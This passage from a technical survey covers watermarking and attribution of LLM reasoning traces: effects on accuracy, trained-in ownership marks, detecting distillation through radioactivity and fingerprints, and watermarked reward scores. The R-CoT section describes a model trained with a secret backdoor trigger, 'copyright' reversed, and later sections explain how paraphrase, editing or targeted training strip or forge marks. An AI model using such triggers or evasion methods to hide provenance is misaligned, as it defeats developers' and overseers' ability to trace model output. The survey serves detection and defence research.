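Another model, Gemini 3 Flash, compared the traces on six qualities. Marking the whole output made the reasoning much less efficient and its medical terms less precise. It did less damage to coherence and to the handling of wrong options, and almost none to the diagnosis or its agreement with the reasoning. Marking only the answer left all six unchanged. A physician's ratings broadly agreed with Gemini's on 650 other items, but those items came from models that do not write a separate trace, so the agreement does not directly validate Gemini's judgements about traces.

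Qwen3.5-27B lost 17.5 points even though the diagnosis was almost unchanged, perhaps partly because each response was limited to 10,000 tokens. A model that keeps rechecking its work can reach the limit without choosing an option, and the scoring software counts that response as unanswered.

Marking only the answer doesn't affect the reasoning, but it can slightly reduce accuracy, although Rieff and colleagues call it "essentially free". With δ = 5, two of the models lost 1.5 and 2.1 points, presumably because a boost that strong can change which option the model chooses. With δ = 3, no model lost more than 0.7 points, and the detector caught between 59% and 98% of the marked answers at a false-positive rate of 1%. However, the medical answers contain explanations in prose, and a terse mathematical answer would give the detector less text to test.

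### Distortion-free marks on reasoning

A distortion-free scheme should avoid most of this damage. In the broadest test of this, Sander and colleagues ran Qwen3.5-27B on 12 benchmarks with and without the TextSeal watermark, allowing up to 3,000 tokens of reasoning. The table gives average accuracy for each group of benchmarks at two temperatures.

| | No watermark, 0.6 | TextSeal, 0.6 | No watermark, 1.0 | TextSeal, 1.0 |
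|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics (3) | 71.7% | 72.3% | 70.1% | 70.4% |
| Code (2) | 73.6% | 71.2% | 73.7% | 71.5% |
| Knowledge (3) | 38.5% | 39.2% | 34.9% | 36.0% |
| Common sense (4) | 92.4% | 92.6% | 92.2% | 91.8% |
| All 12 | 70.6% | 70.6% | 69.3% | 69.1% |

On AIME alone, the watermarked model did slightly better at both temperatures. The token limit makes the test stricter, because a watermark that caused much rechecking would have left the model without room to finish. But it also excludes very long traces.

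The drop on code came mostly from HumanEval, where accuracy fell from 97.0% to 93.3% at the lower temperature, a loss of about six programs. The programs that failed only with the watermark all lacked the same line, an import that Python needs for certain type annotations. A single secret key could cause this, because many answers to coding problems begin with the same few tokens and the key can favour leaving out the import each time.

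Repeating the test with five keys supports this explanation. On HumanEval, the watermarked model averaged 97.6%, compared with 97.1% for the unmarked model over five random seeds. AIME accuracy was 40.6% with the watermark and 41.0% without it. However, the watermarked model's HumanEval scores varied more, with a standard deviation of 2.4 points instead of 0.9. A company that uses one key for every customer should test that key, since a good average over all keys does not rule out a bad one.

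In the repeated runs, accuracy on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, was about 87%, compared with about 50% in the main results. The difference is unexplained, but accuracy rose for both watermarked and unwatermarked output, so the cause was probably the way the software extracted answers.

Sander and colleagues found one possible sign of disturbed reasoning in a different model, GPT-OSS-20B. Across 6,000 questions in five languages, it used an average of 207 reasoning tokens without the watermark and 240 with it, an increase of 16%. They attribute this to chance, but the traces were longer in all five languages, by 28% in Arabic and Hindi. Loops caused by repeated windows could also explain the increase. The answers were not noticeably worse. Human judges preferred the watermarked answer in 643 cases and the unmarked one in 620, and had no clear preference in the other 4,737.

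Rieff and colleagues also found only a small drop in accuracy, 0.9 points, when they watermarked the 14-billion-parameter model Phi-4 using DipMark, a distortion-free scheme, with a fixed key. But the share of its responses that chose the right option despite flawed reasoning rose from 11.4% to 15.0%.

### The conflicting results for SynthID-Text

These effects are tiny compared with the drop ReasonMark reports for Qwen3 with SynthID-Text, from 70.0% to 52.3% accuracy on AIME. Other measurements make it unlikely that tournament sampling itself caused that drop.

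The closest comparison comes from Sander and colleagues, who generated reasoning traces with a DeepSeek model, a smaller relative of one of the two models in the ReasonMark experiments. The model attempted 5,000 mathematics problems at a temperature of 1.0, and the researchers kept a response only if it finished its reasoning, avoided long repetitions and reached the right answer. With SynthID-Text, 48.2% of responses passed, compared with 48.0% without a watermark. With this many problems, a true loss of more than about two points is unlikely. Only 39.8% passed with Gumbel-max, because it led to repetitive loops more often.

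Rieff and colleagues tested SynthID-Text on six models that reason within their answers. With two competitors per match, the distortion-free setting, accuracy changed by between −1.2 and +2.1 points. With four competitors, which makes the scheme biased, Llama-3.1-8B's accuracy fell from 72.8% to 48.4%. Too many competitors could explain a loss as large as the one ReasonMark reports. But extra competitors also strengthen the watermark, and SynthID-Text had the lowest AUC of all 13 schemes on AIME. For this explanation to hold, a biased setting would have to greatly reduce accuracy while adding very little signal.

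A difference in temperature doesn't explain the drop in accuracy well either. Running the watermarked model at a higher temperature than the unmarked one could have lowered its accuracy, but in the TextSeal tests, raising the temperature from 0.6 to 1.0 lowered the unmarked model's AIME accuracy by only 4.3 points. A higher temperature would also have made the watermark easier to detect.

A software fault is the most likely explanation for the loss. In the ReasonMark experiments, SynthID-Text and the Unbiased scheme both made ordinary web text more surprising to a separate language model, which a distortion-free scheme should not do on average. If the software failed to turn the watermark off when a window of tokens recurred, the model could have got stuck in loops. Such a fault would have more chances to occur in long AIME traces than in short GSM8K solutions, and the loss was much larger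 on AIME (17.7 points, compared with 3.5). Liu and colleagues do not report the temperature or the SynthID-Text settings, so this explanation remains a guess. Running the same software with true random numbers instead of keyed ones would show whether the key or the surrounding code caused the loss.

### Marks in the content of the reasoning

Two recent methods train a mark into the model instead of adding it through the sampler. Both are meant to prove that someone has copied a model, rather than to prove where a text came from.

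*Echoes within the Reasoning* (Lu, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes BiCoT, which places its mark at the tokens that most influence the final answer. In school-level mathematics, these are mostly digits. A sampling-based watermark can do little with digits, but BiCoT changes the model's hidden state, the list of numbers the network computes internally at each token, so it does not need to change which digit the model writes.

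The owner chooses a secret direction v and trains the model to reduce

(1/T) Σ [ M‖h − v‖² + (1 − M)(h · v)² ],

where h is the hidden state scaled to length 1, and M is 1 at influential tokens and 0 elsewhere. The first term pulls the hidden states at influential tokens towards v. The second keeps the other states perpendicular to v, so that they carry none of the mark. Further terms preserve the model's performance and keep its predictions close to the original ones.

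To check a suspected copy, the owner sends it ordinary prompts and reads the probabilities of the most likely next tokens, typically the top 40. The mark shifts the probabilities of certain tokens that the owner identified during training. Later fine-tuning can shift them too, so the owner first subtracts the typical shift and then looks for the pattern that v would produce.

BiCoT identified every marked copy of four models with 7 to 14 billion parameters, at a false-positive rate of one in a thousand. With Qwen2.5-7B, it still identified 99.6% of marked copies after further training on general instructions and 94.6% after the weights were compressed. Accuracy on MMLU fell from 73.2% to 72.4%, and scores on 14 other benchmarks changed by anywhere from −5.4 to +6.1 points. Most of these benchmarks require a short choice or classification, so they are weak evidence of how the watermark affects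 long reasoning.

The test cannot work if the service returns only text, as the researchers acknowledge. For the same reason, BiCoT cannot attribute a trace found in a file.

*R-CoT* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) puts its watermark in behaviour that a reader can see. It trains a model to add unnecessary checking steps when a prompt contains a secret trigger, in this case "copyright" spelled backwards. Without the trigger, the model reasons normally. Reinforcement learning rewards the model for giving a correct answer, using the right format, and placing redundant checks inside its reasoning. The training includes no examples of these checks, so the model develops its own way of writing them.

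The owner tests a suspected copy by sending it problems with the trigger and looking for the extra checks. Zhang and colleagues report that the test still identified more than 95% of cases after fine-tuning and other later training. The owner should also send the same problems without the trigger and compare the results, because ordinary reasoning models often recheck their work, and a strong green list can make them recheck it more.

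R-CoT works only if the service shows its reasoning, and it does not mark the traces that ordinary users receive. A company could train a student model on millions of those traces without encountering the trigger, so the student would not be trained to produce the behaviour.

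## Attributing reasoning traces used as training data

A company that suspects a rival of copying its model may want to know whether its model wrote a particular trace, whether a corpus contains that model's traces, or whether another model was trained on them. A single trace carries the watermark in its tokens, and a corpus carries it in an unknown share of its tokens. A model trained on the traces has only a slight bias in its predictions.

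In a joint advisory from September 2026, the NSA, CISA and FBI accuse six Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and Alibaba, of extracting billions of tokens from American models, partly by getting the models to reveal their chains of thought. The agencies want American developers to look for suspicious accounts, subtly alter the responses those accounts receive, and share intelligence. These immediate measures do not include watermarking.

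Many developers now withhold raw traces. *Watermark Basins* (Chang, Elsahar and colleagues, 2026) reports that this does not prevent distillation. Outsiders have recovered hidden traces from the encrypted blocks that some services return, and a rival can expand answers and short summaries into synthetic traces that train a student model nearly as well as the originals. Open-weight models such as DeepSeek-R1 show their full traces, but whoever runs one controls the sampler and can leave the watermark out. Anthropic applies its watermark to "all generated text" from supported models, but does not specify whether that includes reasoning.

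### Testing one trace

The TextSeal distillation experiment shows how strong the evidence from one trace can be. Sander and colleagues took 5,000 problems from OpenR1-Math-220k, a public mathematics collection, choosing only ones that the student model, Qwen2.5-3B, could not already solve. The teacher, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-14B, wrote solutions of up to 8,192 tokens at a temperature of 1.0 and a top-p of 95%. It wrote one set with each of three watermarks, all using a three-token window, and one set without a watermark. The researchers then removed unfinished, repetitive and incorrect solutions.

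| | Traces kept | Average length in tokens | Mean −log₁₀ p | Median −log₁₀ p |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gumbel-max | 1,991 | about 2,400 | 14.9 | 9.1 |
| SynthID-Text | 2,408 | 3,300–3,500 | 14.4 | 12.1 |
| TextSeal, entropy-weighted | 2,352 | 3,300–3,500 | 33.2 | 27.5 |
| No watermark | 2,400 | 3,300–3,500 | 0.39 | 0.25 |

The unwatermarked traces scored about as expected by chance. Without a watermark, p-values should be spread evenly between 0 and 1, which gives −log₁₀ p a mean of 0.43 and a median of 0.30. The repetition in mathematical writing therefore did not inflate the typical score, though averages are of little use for detecting rare false alarms.

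TextSeal's lead comes partly from its detector, which was the only one to use entropy weighting. TextSeal is Gumbel-max with a second key, so the same weights would probably have helped Gumbel-max at least as much. Trace length also affects the comparison, because the filter removed Gumbel-max's long, repetitive traces and left shorter ones.

Length makes up for the low entropy of these traces. Because the signal-to-noise ratio grows with the square root of the length, −log₁₀ p grows roughly in proportion to the length. The median p-value for a 2,400-token Gumbel-max trace is just under one in a billion. At the same entropy per token, a 600-token trace would typically have a p-value of about one in 800, and a 200-token solution about one in 25.

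The mean of 14.9 is far above the median of 9.1, so a minority of very strong traces, presumably long ones, must be raising it, and most traces give weaker evidence. By the same scaling, a trace needs about 1,500 tokens for an even chance of reaching a p-value of one in a million. A 400-token solution to an easy problem will rarely reach that level, however strong the evidence is on average for hard problems.

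### Searching a corpus

Suppose a company searches a corpus of 100,000 traces for its own and flags every trace with a p-value below one in a million. If none are its own, it should expect 100,000 × 10⁻⁶ = 0.1 false flags, or roughly a 10% chance of at least one. With a threshold of one in a thousand, it should expect about 100 false flags.

The choice of threshold matters most when genuine traces are rare. If the corpus contains 50, the looser threshold might catch nearly all of them, but two thirds of the flags would be wrong. The strict threshold should catch more than half of the 50 if they resemble the Gumbel-max traces in the experiment, and a false flag remains unlikely.

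This arithmetic relies on a false-positive rate that is hard to verify. In Sander and colleagues' test on Wikipedia passages of 256 tokens, the unweighted detectors' real rates stayed close to the nominal ones down to about one in 10,000. If the nominal rate were one in a million but the real rate on mathematical traces were one in 10,000, the company would get 10 false flags instead of 0.1. It can check the rate by scoring the corpus with random keys that nobody has used to watermark text. A hundred such keys give ten million tests, and about ten of them should produce p-values below one in a million if the nominal rate is accurate.

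False positives can also occur in groups. Solutions to competition problems share many stock phrases, and some of these score high by chance under any given key. Every trace that uses those phrases then scores slightly higher, regardless of who wrote it. A group of flagged traces that share the same boilerplate is therefore weaker evidence than the same number of unrelated traces.

Pooling traces helps when they are short. Suppose one contributor supplied 300-token traces with the same entropy as the Gumbel-max traces. Each would have at best about a 1% chance of passing the strict threshold. Ten of them, scored together as 3,000 tokens, would typically give a p-value of about 10⁻¹¹. The detector must remove repeats across the whole pool, not just within each trace.

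The company should decide which traces to pool before it sees their scores, for example by contributor, file or upload date. If it picks the highest-scoring traces and tests them together, the p-value will be small even for an unwatermarked corpus. If only half of the pool's tokens come from the watermarked model, the signal halves and the pool must be four times as large to compensate.

In principle, the company could test the entire corpus at once. Suppose 75 million tokens remain after it removes repeats. If 1% of them are watermarked, the total would be about 11 standard deviations above average. That would be a very clear result, but it would not show which traces were watermarked. If only 0.1% are watermarked, the total would be about 1.1 standard deviations above average.

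At this scale, however, a tiny flaw in the test looks like a watermark. If the keyed numbers made ordinary text score 0.1% too high on average, the total for an unwatermarked corpus would be almost 9 standard deviations above its expected value. For their experiment, Sander and colleagues chose keys whose numbers were evenly spread on unwatermarked text. A company would need to check its key in the same way, on text similar to the corpus.

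Outsiders can't run any of these searches without access to a detector. Anthropic offers its detector in a private preview to groups such as regulators, fact-checkers and independent researchers, and to some businesses that must check their own Claude output. A developer that wants to keep Claude's traces out of its training data has no public tool to do so.

### What a match shows

A very small p-value is strong evidence that a sampler used the key to choose many of the tokens, but not that the trace is intact. If someone replaces 300 tokens of a 3,000-token trace with a false step or a hidden instruction, the expected total falls from about 7.0 to 6.3 standard deviations above average, and the p-value remains below one in a billion. A training team that relied on its own watermark to approve traces would accept the altered one.

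An unaltered trace may also be unsafe to train on. The watermark depends on which tokens the sampler chose, not on whether the reasoning is correct or harmless, and a user can ask a model to write a bad argument. Someone who obtained the key, or worked out enough of the pattern from published output, could also forge the watermark.

A watermark match doesn't identify who collected the trace. Anthropic states that its watermark contains no information about the user, organisation or conversation. A customer may have published the trace with permission, and a rival may have found it in a public dataset. The developer would need its own logs to show that a particular account extracted the trace.

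Editing weakens the evidence gradually. With a window of three, each token's score depends on that token and the three before it. If an editor replaces a random tenth of the tokens, about 0.9⁴ = 66% of the scores survive, so the detector needs about 2.3 times as much text. Unlike these random replacements, real edits to mathematics are likely to change the wording of explanations more than the equations, and the wording contains most of the watermark signal.

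A complete rewrite or summary by another model removes the watermark because that model chooses all the words. Anthropic likewise lists heavy editing, paraphrase, translation and mixing with other writing as reasons why Claude's text may lack a detectable mark. A developer that hides raw traces can watermark the summaries its own service writes, then search for that watermark. But a summary is much shorter than the trace, so the developer would usually have to pool many of them.

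### How a student inherits the watermark

A rival's training data may be inaccessible, but training on watermarked text can leave part of the watermark in the rival's model. Researchers call this property radioactivity, a term first used for marked images. Sander, Fernandez and colleagues extended the idea to text watermarks in 2024, showing that a language model trained on watermarked text acquires a detectable preference for the tokens that the watermark key favours. *Watermarking across Modalities for Content Tracing and Generative AI* (Fernandez, 2025) devotes a chapter to that work.

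A distortion-free watermark leaves every token's probability unchanged on average over all possible keys, but the teacher uses only one or two, so its traces contain consistent biases that a student can learn. Suppose the teacher is equally likely to follow "so we can" with "write" or "express", and the key favours "write" after those three words. The teacher then repeats that choice across thousands of traces, and the student learns it as if it were an ordinary pattern in mathematical English.

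The 2024 work included one test for suspects whose weights are available and another that needs only their output. Sander and colleagues applied the first to reasoning traces in 2026. They fine-tuned Qwen2.5-3B on the retained traces for three passes using LoRA, a method that trains a small set of added weights. The test then had three steps:

1. The software feeds an original teacher trace into the student. At each position, it records the token the student considers most likely to come next, then continues with the teacher's actual token.
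2. It looks up the keyed number for the student's prediction, using the teacher's three preceding tokens as the window.
3. It removes repeats, adds up the scores over all the traces and calculates a p-value.

When a phrase repeats within a trace, the student may predict the next word by copying it from the earlier occurrence. That word would score high because the teacher's watermark selected it, even if the student had never trained on the traces. The software therefore scores each window only at its first occurrence in a trace. It also counts each combination of window and predicted token only once across all traces, which left between 1.4 and 2.2 million scored predictions per watermark.

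For the TextSeal student, a comparison of detectors gave a p-value of 2.1 × 10⁻⁸⁴ with equal weights and 3.7 × 10⁻¹¹⁰ with entropy-based weights. The paper's full results list a much larger value for the same watermark, about 10⁻³⁶, although that test also used entropy weights. The paper does not explain the difference. The corresponding values were about 10⁻²⁵ for Gumbel-max and 3 × 10⁻¹⁴ for SynthID-Text. All of these values are far below any reasonable significance threshold, so the discrepancy affects comparisons between methods more than the finding that the watermark transferred.

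These tiny p-values come from a very small bias in a very large sample. For Gumbel-max, a p-value of 10⁻²⁵ over 1.4 million predictions implies an average score only about 0.9% above chance. Detecting a bias that small at a threshold of one in a thousand takes more than 120,000 predictions. If the student's own writing had the same bias, a 2,400-token solution would score only 0.4 standard deviations above chance. A detector is therefore unlikely to mistake one of the student's solutions for the teacher's.

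None of the watermarks noticeably reduced what the student learned. The student's accuracy on GSM8K was 78.8% with Gumbel-max traces, 79.9% with TextSeal and 75.2% with SynthID-Text, compared with 75.5% for the unwatermarked control. The differences between watermarks are probably noise, since the control student's accuracy rose by 3.3 points when it was trained on fewer traces (1,991 instead of 2,400).

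### When the evidence is diluted or out of reach

This test requires the student's weights, or at least its top prediction after any text the investigator chooses. It also requires the original traces. A developer that knows which accounts to suspect may have them in its logs. If it doesn't know which accounts to suspect, adding millions of unrelated responses to the test would dilute the signal, just as unwatermarked text in a corpus does.

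Every training example in the TextSeal experiment came from the watermarked teacher, but a rival would probably combine several sources. In *Watermark Robustness and Radioactivity May Be at Odds in Federated Learning*, Huang, Shao and Baluta (2025) studied small models trained by 30 participants. Each participant trains on its own data, and a server averages their updates. Two participants, with 6.6% of the data between them, used text from a model with a green-list watermark and a boost of δ = 3. The table gives the p-values for two kinds of text after training.

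| Student size | Web text | Instructions and answers |
|---|---|---|
| 160 million parameters | 1.3 × 10⁻³ | 1.6 × 10⁻¹¹ |
| 410 million parameters | 2.4 × 10⁻⁸ | 5.0 × 10⁻²⁴ |

Raising the watermarked share to 30% lowered the smaller model's p-value on web text to 3 × 10⁻¹⁴. So a small share can be enough for detection, at least with a strong, biased watermark on ordinary text. This may not hold for distortion-free watermarks on mathematics, which has less entropy.

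Some watermarks are not radioactive. The same study tested a distortion-free scheme that takes its random numbers from a fixed sequence instead of calculating them from the preceding tokens. Students trained on its output had p-values close to 0.5. The same phrase can be paired with different random numbers each time, so the student has no consistent preference to learn. Even the green-list signal disappeared when the server discarded updates that looked unlike the rest.

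The output-only test from 2024 avoids the need for weights and traces. It has the suspect write new text and looks for an excess of favoured tokens, but it works only where the new text reproduces windows that the watermark influenced. Chang and colleagues found that it became much weaker with longer windows and when the teacher had written at a low temperature. Their replacement, WM-Basin, looks for a broader resemblance between the suspect's text and text written with the key:

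1. The investigator collects the suspect's answers to a set of problems. On other problems, the teacher writes answers with the real key and with hundreds of decoy keys that it has never used in its service.
2. For each collection, the software calculates how a small, separate model's weights would have to change to make that text more likely. This change is called a gradient.
3. The software removes the 100 directions in which the gradients of ordinary, unwatermarked models vary most, because these mainly reflect the subject and style of the answers.
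4. It compares what remains of the suspect's gradient with what remains for each key, and ranks the keys by similarity.

If M is the number of decoys, the p-value is

p = (1 + number of decoys that score at least as high as the real key) / (M + 1).

The ranking gives a valid p-value because the real key and the decoys come from the same random process. If the suspect never learned from the watermarked text, each key is equally likely to rank first. With 999 decoys, the smallest possible p-value is one in a thousand. The teacher has to answer the build problems under all 1,000 keys, but the developer can reuse those answers for every suspect.

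Chang and colleagues tested 1,200 student models trained on mathematical reasoning traces from the same DeepSeek teacher. The table shows the share of these models detected at a false-positive rate of one in a thousand.

| | Window of one token | Window of three tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Output-only test from 2024 | 29% | 1.3% |
| WM-Basin | 79% | 45% |

The new test is a large improvement, but with a three-token window it still misses more than half of the students. A one-token window recurs far more often, so a student has more chances to learn each preference. But as mentioned earlier, it also makes the pattern easier for outsiders to work out.

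The signal was still detectable after the student was compressed, had some of its weights removed, or was trained further with reinforcement learning. Continued training on unwatermarked text could hide the signal from WM-Basin by changing how the student writes, although a test with access to the weights still found it. A negative result for a hosted model is therefore weak evidence that its developer did not use the traces.

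### Recognising a teacher without a watermark

Students can also pick up their teachers' unintended habits. In *Who Taught You That?*, Wadhwa, Shaib and colleagues (2025) tried to identify a student's teacher from a list of candidates. Comparing short word sequences was unreliable. Comparing part-of-speech patterns, such as a determiner followed by an adjective and a noun, worked better because students copied their teachers' preferred sentence structures. The tasks were summarisation, question answering and instruction following, so it is unclear how much of this applies to mathematical reasoning, where equations interrupt the sentences.

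Rawat, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Reference-Based Distillation Detection in LLMs*, used an earlier version of the student for comparison. For each candidate teacher, their method measures how much better the student predicts the teacher's text than the earlier version does. If ℓ is the average of −ln p over the tokens, the score is

ℓ(earlier version) − ℓ(student).

Suppose the student's average is 0.50 on text from teacher A and 0.70 on text from teacher B. A's lower average may only mean that its text is easier to predict. If the earlier version's averages were 0.55 and 0.95, training lowered the average by 0.05 for A and 0.25 for B, which suggests that the student was trained on B's text.

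In controlled tests with four candidate teachers, this method identified the teacher of all 19 students, at least 12 of which learned from either Qwen3-8B or GPT-OSS-120B. Without the earlier version, the same probabilities identified none of the students of those two teachers. The researchers also found that OpenAI's o1 and o3 models use unusual Unicode characters more often than other models, and that this pattern persists in students trained on their output.

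The comparison requires the suspect model's token probabilities, an earlier version of that model that did not learn from the same teacher, and a list of candidate teachers. The evaluation focused on students that learned from a single teacher in the final stage of training, but a rival might combine several.

A fingerprint is also harder to interpret than a watermark. A developer chooses a watermark's key at random, so an unrelated model's output should match it only by chance. A fingerprint relies on writing habits, which two models may share because they trained on the same public text or learned from the same third model. Rawat and colleagues found that R1 was the best match for Alibaba's QwQ-32B among the candidates they tried. This suggests a link between the two models, but not necessarily that Alibaba trained QwQ on R1's output.

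### Marks in the method or the score

A developer can also watermark its traces after the model has written them. *Protecting Language Models Against Unauthorized Distillation through Trace Rewriting* (2026) describes rewriting traces so that they are less useful for training and carry a watermark that the developer can verify in a student model. More capable students lost more performance. Rewriting can change whole phrases or steps, so it allows more freedom than sampling one token at a time. But paying customers who read the traces would also receive the rewritten reasoning.

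Some student models are trained without any of the teacher's text. A company can have its model write solutions, pay for a stronger model to score them, and use the scores as rewards in reinforcement learning. A text watermark is useless here because the student generates all the text it trains on. *Radioactive Feedback* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2026) puts the watermark in the scores instead.

The scoring service chooses a few features, called carriers, that can each take two forms, and secretly rewards one form of each. Some carriers are superficial, such as the choice between single and double quotation marks, or between "Therefore" and "So" before a conclusion. Others concern the method, such as whether a solution to a geometry problem uses coordinates. If a solution deserves at least 60 points out of 100, the service adds 5 points if the solution uses the rewarded form and subtracts 5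 if it uses the other. Two solutions whose scores differ by more than 10 points before this adjustment therefore keep their order.

To test a suspect model, the service gives it new problems. Each correct answer counts as +1 if it uses the preferred form, −1 if it uses the other and 0 if neither applies. Incorrect answers count as 0. The service averages these values over all the problems and compares the result with those of 100 models trained without the marked scores.

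In two settings with four carriers each, all eight students trained on marked scores ranked above all 100 reference models. The students averaged 6.6 to 8.3 points per 100 problems, and the weakest was at least 5 points above the highest reference model. None of 40 models from other families crossed the threshold. In one setting, GPT-6 Astra scored the work of a 30-billion-parameter Qwen model, and the carriers were ways of solving problems. The preferences also appeared on mathematics and coding benchmarks not used for training.

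This approach avoids the shortage of uncertain tokens. Once a model has begun a coordinate proof, much of the algebra may be nearly forced, but the model could have chosen a different method. Each answer supplies at most one such choice, so a single trace would provide almost no evidence, and the service needs hundreds of answers from a student. Even the weakest marked students were detectable with 400 answers.

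The statistical claim is also weaker than a text watermark's. With 100 reference models, the smallest possible p-value is 1/101, and zero false alarms in 40 controls is consistent with a true false-alarm rate as high as 7%. Four carriers allow only 16 combinations of preferences, so two services could easily choose the same one.

Ordinary further training did not remove the preferences, and preferences for solution methods persisted more than preferences for formatting. Training aimed at the carriers weakened the preferences much more. In the GPT-6 Astra setting, the marked student initially followed the preferred forms about 15 percentage points more often than an unmarked one. The difference fell to 7.2 points after 2,048 steps of training on balanced examples, and to 1.8 points after the same amount of reinforcement learning against the mark.
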